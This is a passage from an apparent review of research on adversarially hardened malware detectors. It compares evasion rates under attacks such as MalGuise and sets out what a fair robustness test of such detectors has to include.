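Neither kind of hardening clearly helped against the other attack. MalGuise hardening left the detector fully exposed to pixel changes. The pixel-hardened detectors did about as well against MalGuise as the unhardened detector, given that the unhardened detector's miss rate varied by almost 9 points from month to month. This isn't surprising, since the pixel attack makes a tiny change everywhere, while MalGuise makes large changes in a few places. Neither set of permitted alterations contains the other, so a detector that resisted every permitted pixel change could still miss malware altered by MalGuise.

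The unhardened detector was already fairly resistant to MalGuise. As a check, the researchers ran the same attack on MalConv, and over 90% of the samples evaded it, compared with about 13% for AdvDA. They attribute the difference to AdvDA's image network, which responds less to small local changes. In this case, the choice of detector mattered more than hardening.

### Whether robustness passes from old malware to new

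AdvDA has many old samples and few new ones. Against the small pixel attack, the miss rate was 28.6% when the defender altered only the new samples and 3.2% when the defender altered both old and new. Robustness learned on old malware evidently carried over to new malware.

For MalGuise, altering the old samples as well gained only 1.9 points, and it cut the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught from 70.0% to 31.3%. It also raised the time needed each month from 0.8 hours to 18.4. Li, Akil and Bertino explain that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the detector learns little from them about other programs. Detection of unaltered malware may have fallen simply because the altered samples replaced the originals in the training data, much as under the "replace" rule in Novo and Morla's experiment. Keeping the originals as well might have avoided the damage, but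 the study didn't try this.

The monthly tests show that hardening can survive a month's change in malware, but they don't show how long it would last without renewal. The Android detectors with learned hardening provide some evidence, because their 9.9% miss rate was measured on malware up to two years newer than the training data. However, that test included only malware that every detector still recognised before the attack, and after two years such malware is a small and probably unusual part of the total.

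### What a fair test has to include

Researchers need a strong attack to tell whether a detector is robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) re-examined several hardened Android detectors. One of them, PAD-SMA, adds a second model that looks for signs of alteration. In its original evaluation, none of 15 attacks got more than 16.55% of samples past it, even with no limit on the number of changed features. In the new tests, an existing gradient attack got 79.90% past it, and a new attack designed for yes-or-no features got 94.56% past it. Two other hardened detectors missed 99.45% and 96.62% of samples under the new attack.

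A minor technical choice in an attack can make a weak detector look robust. Gradient attacks produce fractional values, which the attacker must round to yes or no. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only the rounding in one older attack, and its success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. The new attack got 36.34% of samples past PAD-SMA while changing fewer than ten features. All these attacks alter feature vectors, so they might succeed less often when they have to produce working malware.

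The choice of test malware matters as much as the attack. Li, Akil and Bertino count evasion only among malware that all nine of their detectors catch before the attack. This makes the comparison fair, since every detector faces the same samples, but it hides the malware that a detector misses anyway. A rough estimate of total misses combines the two:

$$\text{total misses} = 1 - (\text{share caught unaltered}) \times (1 - \text{evasion rate})$$

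| Hardened on | Evasion rate under MalGuise | Total misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9% | 39% |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 5.1% | 34% |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 3.2% | 70% |

The detector with the lowest evasion rate misses by far the most malware. Hardening only on new malware is still worthwhile, but it lowers total misses by about 5 points, much less than the drop in the evasion rate suggests. The true totals are probably higher, because malware that only some detectors catch should be easier to disguise than malware that all nine catch.

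The labelling rule also affects the result. McFadden and colleagues normally count an app as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it. When they required four, REPLICANT's black-box success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The stricter rule leaves clearer cases of malware, which makes it easier to train a good stand-in detector and brings more samples into the test. Two studies with different labelling rules could therefore report very different miss rates for equally robust detectors.

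A fair test of a hardened detector needs at least these elements:

- The attack from the hardening loop starts afresh against the finished detector, with more effort than it had during training.
- At least one capable attack that played no part in hardening also targets the finished detector.
- The attacker has some alterations that the defender didn't have, and the altered malware still works.
- The test malware is newer than the training data. If the defender updates the detector during the test, the attacker may respond to each update.
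- The results include malware that the detector misses without any attack, along with false alarms on benign software from the same period.
- Several independent training runs show how much the results vary by chance.

None of these studies meets every requirement. McFadden and colleagues come closest, but they tested monthly retraining only against attackers who never adapted, and gave the attacker new fragments only in a test without monthly retraining. A combined test would have the attacker collect new fragments each month while the defender collects new labels.
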